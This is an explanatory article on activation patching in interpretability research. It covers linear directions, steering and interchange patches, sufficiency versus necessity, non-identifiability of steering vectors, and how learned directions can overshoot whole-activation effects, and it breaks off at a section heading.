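# What patching a model along one linear direction shows, and what several subspaces or a nonlinear code can hide

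## What does it mean to patch a model along one direction?

Activation patching is a technique for studying how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites some of the numbers it has computed partway through, lets the rest of the computation run and checks the output. If the output changes, those numbers mattered to it, at least under the conditions of the experiment. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the internal procedures of trained networks. It is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing.

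To patch a model along one direction, a researcher changes a single quantity at some point in the network and leaves everything else there unchanged. Suppose that raising this quantity makes a language model label false statements as true. One might naturally conclude that the model stores truth in that quantity and that its answers normally depend on it. Many published claims that a model "represents" or "uses" a concept rest on this kind of inference.

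### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers transforms these lists and produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes for one input at one layer and one token position. The layer and position together are the *site*.

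*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network as keeping a running sum at each token position, called the residual stream. This sum consists of the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map ("reads" from it) and adds its result back through another ("writes" to it). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) often works with only 64 or 128. Different components can therefore use different parts of the stream, and what one component adds stays there until another cancels it.

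No single coordinate of the stream is special, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices around it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A researcher looking for a feature therefore has no reason to prefer a single coordinate to a mixture of several, and has to consider directions in general.

A *direction* d is a vector of length one. The value of an activation h along d is the dot product d·h, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The vector (d·h)d is the projection of h onto the line through d, and the remainder, h − (d·h)d, is perpendicular to d. For h = (3, 1) and d = (1, 0), the value is 3 and the remainder is (0, 1).

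### Why researchers expect features to be directions

A feature, in the broad sense that interpretability research mostly uses, is any property of the input that a network might keep track of: whether a sentence is positive, whether a noun is plural, whether a statement is true. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks encode features as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version that made the phrase popular. If features 1, 2 and so on have values x₁, x₂, … on some input, the activation is

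h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where each w is the fixed direction of one feature. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear.

There are three reasons to expect networks to encode features linearly. A neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, so a simple layer naturally produces linear codes. The next layer can pick up a linearly encoded feature in one step, whereas a nonlinear code would usually need several. Linear codes may also help a network generalise to new combinations of features. Under the hypothesis, a network can still represent more features than it has dimensions. When features are rare enough that few occur together, the network can give them directions that are only roughly perpendicular and still work despite the interference. This is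 called superposition. In one toy model, five features share two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method. They distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong form. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a given counterexample is not one of the features the hypothesis covers. They recommend stating each claim for one model, one location, one feature and one dataset. The choice of feature matters because, in a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes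 for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

Even where the hypothesis holds, "the direction of a feature" can mean either the vector along which a network adds the feature or the vector that best recovers it, a distinction made in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026). Let "cat" have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (1, 1), ignoring lengths. The activation (3, 1) then contains two units of "cat" and one of "happy". To read "cat" without interference, a probe has to be perpendicular to "happy", so its vector is (1, −1), and its dot product with the activation is 3 − 1 = 2. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises "cat" by one and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the probe vector (1, −1) raises "cat" by two and reduces "happy" to zero. A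 researcher who fits a probe for a feature and then pushes the activation along it may therefore change other features too.

### Five operations on one activation

Suppose the model is running on input B and has activation h_B = (3, 1). Another input, A, gives h_A = (−1, 4) at the same site. The direction is again d = (1, 0).

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with a probe | d·h_B | 3; the activation stays (3, 1) |
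| Additive patch with α = 2 | h_B + αd | (5, 1) |
| Interchange patch | h_B + (d·h_A − d·h_B)d | (−1, 1) |
| Whole-activation patch | h_A | (−1, 4) |
| Directional ablation | h_B − (d·h_B)d | (0, 1) |

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher fits to labelled activations. It does not change them. The other four operations alter the activation, and the model then continues its computation with the altered value.

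The *additive patch*, also called steering, adds the same multiple of d to every activation. The *interchange patch* replaces input B's value along d with input A's and leaves the rest of B's activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives it in the form shown in the table. *Directional ablation* sets the value along d to zero. All three compute h + cd and differ only in c, which is a constant for the additive patch, the difference between the two inputs' values along d for the interchange patch, and minus the current value for directional ablation. An interchange patch therefore always gives a value along d that the model produces on some input, while an additive patch can give any value. The full vector may still be new in both cases. Here the interchange patch yields (−1, 1), which neither input produces.

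The *whole-activation patch* is the coarsest of the four. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart and measures how much the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this at each site shows where the difference between the two landmarks passes through the network, but not which part of the activation carries it.

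That requires patching something smaller, and single coordinates are often the wrong choice. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns "true" only when both are 1. Its activation is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. Its output is the sum of the activation's two coordinates minus 1.8, and a positive output counts as true. For the input (0, 1), the activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.2, which counts as false.

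A researcher might want to change only the first input's value from 0 to 1 inside the network. Copying the first coordinate from a run on (1, 1), where it equals 0.60, gives an output of −0.26, which still counts as false even though both values should now be 1. The patch fails because the network spreads the first input over both coordinates, along d = (0.94, 0.34). An interchange patch along that direction produces the activation (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which counts as true. In a network this small, a researcher can calculate d from the weights. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn the direction or subspace whose interchange has the desired effect.

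### Sufficiency and necessity

A feature's value at a site is *sufficient* for a behaviour if patching it in there is enough to produce the behaviour, on the stated inputs and at the stated patch size. It is *necessary* if the behaviour fails when the feature is unavailable there.

Heimersheim and Nanda tie sufficiency and necessity to the two ways of running a patching experiment. Both need a clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. *Denoising* copies a clean value into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, which tests sufficiency. *Noising* copies a corrupted value into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests necessity. The tests are usually slightly different for single directions. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) treat additive steering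 as the test of sufficiency and directional ablation as evidence of necessity. They confirm that safety-trained refusal of harmful requests, the best-known single-direction case, passes both.

The two tests can give different results for the same value. Take the small network again, with (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one. Restoring the first input's value along d in the corrupted run gives −0.52, which is still false because the second input is still 0. Corrupting that value in the clean run gives −1.2, which breaks the behaviour. By these tests, the value is necessary but not sufficient. Now change the constant from 1.8 to 0.5, so that the network outputs "true" when either input is 1. Restoring the value gives 0.78, which recovers the behaviour, and corrupting it gives 0.10, which is still true. The value is now sufficient but not necessary, even though the two networks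 differ only in the constant and encode the first input along the same direction. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for AND and OR gates built from larger components.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of necessity. It treats necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which requires a model of what stays fixed while the component is missing. An average drop in performance after an ablation is not enough to support such a claim. The paper still endorses running both tests as a practical step. The definition of necessity above is weaker and experimental. It describes what the rest of the network does when the feature is unavailable, including any compensation.

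Each verdict holds only relative to four choices.

The result of a patch depends partly on its site. A late activation already includes the effects of everything before it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, an early attention head and a later neuron together complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings the behaviour back, but restoring only the head does not, even though the circuit needs both. Experiments on single directions sometimes use different sites for different tests. Wang and colleagues add refusal directions at the best layer but by default remove them from every layer in the middle third of the model, so the two results do not concern quite the same place.

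A patch can reveal only what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. Swapping the Colosseum prompt for the Louvre prompt shows how the model handles landmarks, but swapping it for its Italian translation shows how the model handles language and may reveal nothing about how it recalls facts.

The size of a patch can change the result. In the first version of the small network, with both inputs at 0, an additive patch of size 1 along d leaves the answer false. A patch of size 2 makes it true, even though no input produces a value of 2 along d. In real models, patch size is hard to interpret on its own because the length of activations varies between layers and models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports patch sizes as a share of the median activation length at the layer, which makes them easier to compare.

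The apparent effect of a patch also depends on how the output is measured. Raising a logit by 2 can add one or forty percentage points to a token's probability, depending on the starting probability, and a count of changed answers misses any effect too small to change an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers most, but they warn that it can also improve when a patch only lowers the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

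### Readable, effective and used

Three claims about a direction are easy to run together.

The feature is *readable* along d if a probe can recover its value from d·h, which shows that the information is present. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

The direction d is *effective* if intervening to move the activation along d changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

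The model *uses* the direction d if, on ordinary inputs and without intervention, its activations vary along d with the feature's value, a later computation (the *readout*) extracts that value from d, and the output depends on the result.

The gap between the first two claims is well documented. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, and found that the value along a vision–language axis was informative throughout the early layers, 0 to 15. Intervening along the same axis had its largest single-layer effect at layer 5, but the probe's accuracy did not stand out there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a starker case. A linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, yet adding the probe's direction in doses of up to 8.6 per cent of the median activation length produced no dose-dependent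 change in how often the model answered truthfully. The experiment covered only small doses, and it could detect only an increase because the model's rate of truthful answers was zero before the patch.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single truth-probe direction in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active components drawn from thousands of candidates. They ranked the components by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 12 components appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 shared components flipped 13 per cent of the answers, while removing 16 that ranked highly only by alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing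 random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the team built the rankings on half of the data and tested them on the other half, these figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent. The order stayed the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only components was smaller, and removing the probe-only components clearly still had an effect.

The step from showing that a patch is effective to concluding that the model uses the direction has had less scrutiny, partly because common definitions remove it. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, then count a linear representation as causally used if intervening on it produces the corresponding change in output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, likewise treats steerability as the question of whether the model uses a signal for its decisions. Under such definitions,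 any successful patch shows use. Papers also tend to describe results in words that can suggest more than the method supports. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half allowed such a reading, for instance where a patching result was described with the verb "encodes". Their pilot study graded what verbs can imply, which may be more than the papers' authors meant.

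Makelov and colleagues list two properties that a direction d needs for an interchange patch along it to work. The activations on the two inputs must differ along d, or the patch changes nothing, and moving the activation along d must be able to change the output. A direction can have both properties even if the variation the model itself produces along d isn't what normally drives its output, so there is also a substantive reason to keep the claims apart.

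The inference to test is that if a patch along d, at a given site, on given inputs and at a given size, changes the output as a change in the feature would, then the unpatched model carries the feature along d and computes its output from the feature's value there.

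## What does it show when pushing along a direction changes the behaviour?

An additive patch replaces an activation h with h + αd. To work out what its success can show, take one number that summarises the output, such as the difference between the logits of two answers, and call it z. If everything else in the run stays fixed, z depends only on the activation at the patched site, and for small changes this dependence is almost linear. The gradient w lists how fast z rises with each coordinate of the activation. After the patch,

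z(h + αd) ≈ z(h) + α(w·d)

The formula holds to first order, leaving out terms in α² and higher powers. The effect depends on the size of the patch and how far d points along w, not on how activations vary along d across inputs or whether d is related to a feature.

In the small AND network from the previous section, the output is the sum of the activation's two coordinates minus 1.8, so w = (1, 1) and the formula is exact. When both inputs are 0, the output is −1.8. Pushing along the first input's direction, (0.94, 0.34), which has w·d = 1.28, then changes the answer to "true" once α exceeds 1.41. The second input's direction, (−0.34, 0.94), has w·d = 0.60, so α must exceed about 3. The direction (0.8, −0.6) corresponds to neither input, but it has w·d = 0.2, so pushing along it also changes the answer to "true" once α exceeds 9. Only pushes along (0.71, −0.71) and its opposite, which are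 perpendicular to w, have no effect at any size.

The directions perpendicular to the gradient w fill D − 1 of the D dimensions of activation space, but a randomly chosen direction will almost never be exactly perpendicular to w. The squares of w·d over any full set of D perpendicular unit vectors add up to the squared length of w, so a hundred mutually perpendicular directions can each have a tenth of the gradient's effect per unit. To first order, pushing ten times as hard along any of these hundred directions produces the same change in z as pushing along the gradient. A successful push along d therefore shows that the site can affect the output and that d points partly along a direction that does so. It shows that a push of the stated size along d is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that d is the only direction that would work.

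The formula also helps to explain why a direction that reads a concept well may steer badly. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Linear probes and differences of means detected the concepts almost equally well, scoring 0.940 and 0.942, where 1 means that every text with the concept ranks above every text without it. For steering, on a scale from 0 to 2, the probes scored 0.098 and the differences of means 0.239. Detection depends on how activations vary with the concept, while steering depends on w, which is not used to train the probe. The steering score also counts fluency and how well the text follows the instruction, so it measures more than w·d.

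### Random directions, doses and natural sizes

Almost any direction changes the behaviour at some size of push, so researchers compare the effect of d with that of random directions of the same length. A random unit vector in D dimensions typically has a dot product of about |w|/√D with the gradient w. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64 of the dot product for a unit vector along w itself. A direction that clearly has more effect than random ones is therefore aligned with w by more than chance. This test is easy to pass, because even a direction at 84 degrees to w has nearly seven times the effect of a typical random one.

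The random push has to match the tested push in length wherever the researcher applies it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this by matching the two magnitudes at each token. Shuffled versions of the tested direction make a stricter comparison, because they can keep properties of real activations that random vectors lack. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, found that shuffled directions also affected how the model turned its chosen option into an answer letter.

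A second control varies the dose, α. If the first-order formula holds, the output plotted against α is a straight line with slope w·d. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found such lines in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the response for care, fairness and sanctity. Other behaviours respond very differently. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns across five traits. The effect on autonomy and deference grew with the dose until the output collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium doses, then settled into a new kind of behaviour at high ones. Pushing for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed the model's usual habit of asking the user, without replacing it.

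The paper concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its size. One of its examples is weak evidence for this, because one push was nearly three times as long as the other. At a multiplier of 3, the model's output stayed coherent with the autonomy vector, which had a length of 10.6, and became incoherent with the deference vector, which had a length of 28.5.

A straight line does not identify the direction either, since every direction that is not perpendicular to w gives one at small doses. Its slope is still a better measure than a single success. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) defines steerability as this slope and measures it for differences of means in six models on 38 datasets. Steerability was higher where the two class averages were far apart relative to the scatter within each class (correlation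 0.76). In artificial data with a known feature direction, this ratio of separation to scatter closely tracked how near the difference of means was to that direction. Steep slopes may therefore be more common where the researcher has estimated the feature's direction well. The evidence is correlational, and a third property of the datasets could drive both.

The third control keeps the patch within the range of values that the model produces on its own. In the AND network, this rules out the push of 2 that makes the output "true" when both inputs are 0. Without the control, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the first input alone is enough.

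In language models, researchers more often set the size of the push relative to the activation's length. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses about 15 per cent, which earlier steering work had found effective. This can be a large change along one direction. If an activation had equal-sized components along 4,096 perpendicular directions, each would be about 1.6 per cent of its length, so a 15 per cent push would be nearly ten times as large. Components along feature directions are often larger than this, so the push should be compared with the measured spread of d·h.

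In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same fixed multipliers produced pushes about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 of a two-billion-parameter model as at layer 22, because activations were that much longer. The paper attributes the loss of coherent output at layer 24 to these larger pushes. Wu and colleagues found that the model followed instructions steadily less well as pushes grew, whichever method supplied the direction.

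Too large a dose can also hide an effect. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, large doses made the model give the same answer token, whichever option that token stood for. The experiment swapped the option labels on half of its trials, so the two halves cancelled out and the average looked like no effect. Saturation was complete by a dose of 0.5, but the method's checks had covered only doses up to 0.25.

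### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that we can never tell from a model's behaviour which steering vector is the right one, because infinitely many others produce the same behaviour.

They replace the single number z with the full list of next-token logits, so the gradient becomes a matrix J, the Jacobian, with one row for each logit. A push by αv changes the logits by about αJv. Two steering vectors are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same outputs for every prompt and every strength. The theorem is that, within the linear approximation, every steering vector v has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it.

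Suppose some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, so that v₀ lies in the *null space* of J. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ has the same effect as v, as do v + 2v₀, v + 3v₀ and so on.

The theorem depends on such a v₀ existing, which in turn depends on what the researcher measures. For one scalar measure on one prompt, J has a single row, so D − 1 dimensions are null and the theorem holds without further assumptions. It still applies to typical evaluations. With one score on each of 100 prompts, J has 100 rows, so at least 3,996 of 4,096 dimensions are null.

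The case is weaker for the full next-token distribution. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical figures of about 50,000 vocabulary entries and 2,000 to 8,000 activation dimensions. The Jacobian J then has far more rows than columns, so it need not have a nontrivial null space. Equivalence also requires the same v₀ to be null for every prompt, but the proof treats the Jacobian as one matrix when it actually changes from prompt to prompt. For example, if one prompt has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), their null directions are (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively, so no direction is null for both.

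*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) averages the matrix JᵀJ over inputs and measures how many directions account for most of the average, a more suitable quantity for many prompts. A direction is null for this average only if it is null for every input included.

Measurements on single runs give the non-identifiability argument some support. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) followed small changes through Llama 3.1 8B to the last activation and computed their effective rank, a count of directions weighted by how strongly each one passes changes on. The effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for changes made just before the last layer, but 6.7 for changes made at the start of the network. On any one run, then, a few early directions affect the last activation far more than the rest.

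A weak direction has a small effect, whereas a null direction has none. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians in each of four models, from the middle layer to the last, on prompts from 16 datasets. It fitted power laws to the strengths of the 100 strongest directions in each. A power law falls gradually and never reaches zero, so under that description the size of the "null space" depends on the cutoff a researcher chooses.

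Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using differences of means as steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and scored the generated text with classifiers. Averaged over ten random vectors, the scores with and without the added vectors differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations for every trait, which is usually considered negligible. With 50 random vectors, three of the ten averages exceeded that threshold, the highest at 0.29. When they compared the kind of prompt used for extraction with new topics and genres, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 even on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisier classifiers, but noise would normally shrink a difference measured in standard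 deviations.

The first-order formula predicts these results for any steering vector, including one that points exactly along a feature. A classifier score is one number, and a random vector is almost perpendicular to its gradient, so adding such a vector changes the score little. The perturbations also had length one, while the steering vectors, as the paper defines them, were unnormalised differences of means and may have been much longer. The test shows that steering tolerates noise, but not that the added vector lies in the null space of the full output.

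Their logit measurements suggest that it does not. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as far as steering had. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 113, and the supposedly harmless addition moved them by another 118.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead compare the addition with *replacing* the steering vector by a random one. They count the addition as less disruptive because it moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much. Geometry explains most of this difference, since a replacement removes one vector's effect and inserts another's. If these two shifts are roughly perpendicular and equally long, the total is about √2 times as long as either one, which gives a ratio of about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. For all ten combinations of model and trait, combining the two reported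 shifts by Pythagoras' theorem reproduces the replacement distance to within 15 per cent, so the ratios can be explained without a null space.

The paper estimates the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, which shows where activations vary, not where the output is sensitive. With one activation per prompt, the covariance matrix has a rank of at most 200, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's dimensions would have counted as null whatever the network did with them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian. They also leave the exact nonlinear case unproved.

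Another of their experiments compares the difference of means with the direction of greatest variance. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart, yet the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations in sentiment. The vectors may have worked equally well, or neither may have had much effect. Telling which requires measuring, on the same scale, how much steering changed sentiment compared with unsteered text.

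Success on one behavioural score, or on a few hundred, still leaves most of the steering vector undetermined. Neither the theorem nor the experiments establish the much stronger claim that different vectors are exactly equivalent over all prompts and all tokens.

### The interchange patch has two factors

An interchange patch does not leave the size of the push to the researcher. Let Δ be the difference between the activations on the two inputs, h_A − h_B. The patch moves the activation by (d·Δ)d, so its first-order effect on z is

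(w·d)(d·Δ)

The two factors quantify the two conditions that Makelov and colleagues list for such a patch. An additive patch can succeed along a direction where the two inputs have the same value, but an interchange patch cannot.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive what this product implies for the comparison with a whole-activation patch, whose first-order effect is w·Δ. Take any set of D perpendicular unit vectors d₁, d₂ and so on. Writing the dot product out in those coordinates gives

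w·Δ = (w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + (w·d₂)(d₂·Δ) + …

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the other effects add up to a negative number, meaning the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way. The same holds for averages over many input pairs and for subspaces of any dimension. Tanyel and Ayvaz take w at the midpoint between the two activations, which makes the estimate for the whole especially accurate. They checked their first-order theorems in the proof-checking language Lean.

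Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Replacing the whole activation changes z by 1. So does an interchange along (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs differ. The best direction, however, lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to each:

| Direction d | w·d | d·Δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along Δ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.924, 0.383), halfway between Δ and w | 1.307 | 0.924 | 1.207 |
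| (−0.383, 0.924), perpendicular to the halfway direction | 0.541 | −0.383 | −0.207 |

The last two effects add up to 1, as they must. The halfway direction has the largest effect because its patch moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354), and the output responds to the second coordinate even though the inputs do not differ in it. A patch along the halfway direction alone omits the change along the perpendicular direction, which would move that coordinate back by 0.354. A researcher who assumes that the direction with the largest effect is the best one would choose the halfway direction, with its effect of 1.207, and miss the direction that separates the inputs.

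For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect of patching along a single direction is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). If θ is the angle between w and Δ, this is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole activation. The ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 and 3.4 at 80. Patching along w or Δ has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation, and only directions between them have a larger effect.

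### What happens when training rewards a larger effect

A method that learns its direction by maximising the change in the output tends to find such a mixture. DAS usually minimises a cross-entropy loss, which rewards a larger effect until the probability of the wanted answer is close to 1.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and people, and choosing the right name in a sentence. They began with the last layer's output at the last token. Every influence on the answer passes through that activation, so replacing all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect, T. They then trained single DAS directions with different objectives, using the same three random starting points for each objective, and measured each direction on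 test pairs.

In one task the model reads a film review such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and completes a verdict with "great" or "terrible". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the DAS direction trained with cross-entropy, a single direction in a 896-dimensional space, moved the answer by 3.0 T, three times the effect of swapping the entire review. Across the six small models tested on this task, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 T.

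The result held across many tasks and models. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some direction could reliably produce an effect larger than T, and DAS with cross-entropy found one in 1,096 of them. The median effect with this method ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, penalising the squared distance from each pair's total effect instead of rewarding a larger effect. From the same starting points, DAS ended a median of 3.0 per cent away from T. Another objective, which compares the patched model's whole next-token distribution with the one on the other input, gave medians between 0.91 and 1.06 T. The training objective therefore determines where DAS ends up within the range of effects that the network's weights allow for a single direction.

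The angle formula predicts the size of the excess before any training. For tasks where every example has the same two possible answers, the median angle between the output's gradient and the average change in the activation was 79.7 degrees, which corresponds to a maximum effect of about 3.3 times the total effect. The angle measured on the training pairs predicted the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which the linear approximation fits less well because the model compresses its final logits.

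A single direction does not always exceed T. In one task with twenty different names, no single direction reached T in any model, because different name pairs needed different directions. With 16 or more dimensions, DAS exceeded T on that task too.

Defenders of DAS can reasonably reply that a method that isolates one feature should beat the whole activation if the activation also carries a second feature that works against the first. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on six tasks about singular and plural subjects. The original pairs changed the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister", so the change of noun might have worked against the change of number. In new pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the change of noun as the explanation,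 though a second property of plural forms could still play a part.

Testing on held-out pairs does not remove the excess either, because a shift that all inputs share also applies to new inputs. The excess often disappears when the test sentences have a different construction, but mostly because no single direction can exceed T on those sentences.

Inside the network, patching the whole activation at one position may not give T, because the output can also depend on other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of this patch at each site in the six small models. DAS had a reliably larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no reliable positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

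Much of this excess depends on changes in attention. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched token, even where the whole-activation patch leaves their attention low. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their unpatched values, 58 per cent of the total excess disappeared, while the whole-activation patches kept 90 per cent of their effect. The first-order theory is also less reliable here, since at least one trained direction exceeded its predicted maximum at 4,894 sites.

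The training objective had the same influence at these sites. DAS ended up close to the effect of the whole-activation patch at the same site when trained to match it, but overshot by a median of 0.09 T when trained to reach T. The plain difference of means, which is not trained to change the output, also stayed close to the whole-activation effect. Many published steering and refusal directions are differences of means, so this inflation should matter less for them. That applies only to their use in interchange patches, because Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test additive steering or ablation.

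The comparison also affects how to interpret published results. CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating features, ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output. DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as the whole-activation patch, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute that lead to the excess, not to better localisation. However, when they repeated an experiment in which a sentiment direction had scored 109.8 per cent, the direction did not reliably exceed the whole activation's score of exactly 100.

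### A check for learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction.

1. Measure the whole-activation patch at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and keep the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that figure. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
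3. If the whole-activation patch has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, do not take this as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case they also repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gives very different results for directions that all change the behaviour. The effects below are in multiples of T, and the last row comes from a second template about a doctor and vaccination.

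| Site | Learned direction | Whole activation | Learned, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last activation | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned direction has about the same effect as the network's whole activation. At "cherished" in layer 10, its effect is more than eight times as large as the activation's, and nearly all of it goes through attention. At "very", the whole activation has no clear effect, but the learned direction moves the answer by almost half of T.

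The excess is a real change in the output, so it shows what the network can be made to do from that site. Whether to call it an illusion or an unused capacity is partly a matter of interpretation. But when a patch succeeds, only the effect that the model's own activations can produce is evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

A ratio near one doesn't show that d is the feature's direction either, because the check compares only sizes. The two factors, w·d and d·Δ, can come from different parts of d, one that affects the output and one that changes with the input. In a small linear network built by Makelov and colleagues, patching along such a direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation.

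## Can a patch work through a direction the model does not use?

The effect of an interchange patch along d is about (w·d)(d·Δ), and the two factors can come from different components of d. Makelov and colleagues argue that a patch can therefore succeed along a direction the model does not use in its ordinary computation.

Their argument needs two ingredients. A *disconnected* direction n varies with the input, but no later computation reads it, so w·n = 0. A *dormant* direction m would change the output if something moved the activation along it, but it has almost the same value on all real inputs, so m·Δ ≈ 0. Patching along either one alone does almost nothing. Now let n and m be perpendicular and mix them, so that d = n cos α + m sin α. The effect of a patch along d is then

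(w·d)(d·Δ) = sin α cos α (w·m)(n·Δ)

Patching along the mixture d works because the difference between the inputs along n sets how far the patch moves the activation, and the move is along all of d, including m, which produces the effect. The effect is largest at 45 degrees, where n and m have equal weight.

### A network with three hidden units

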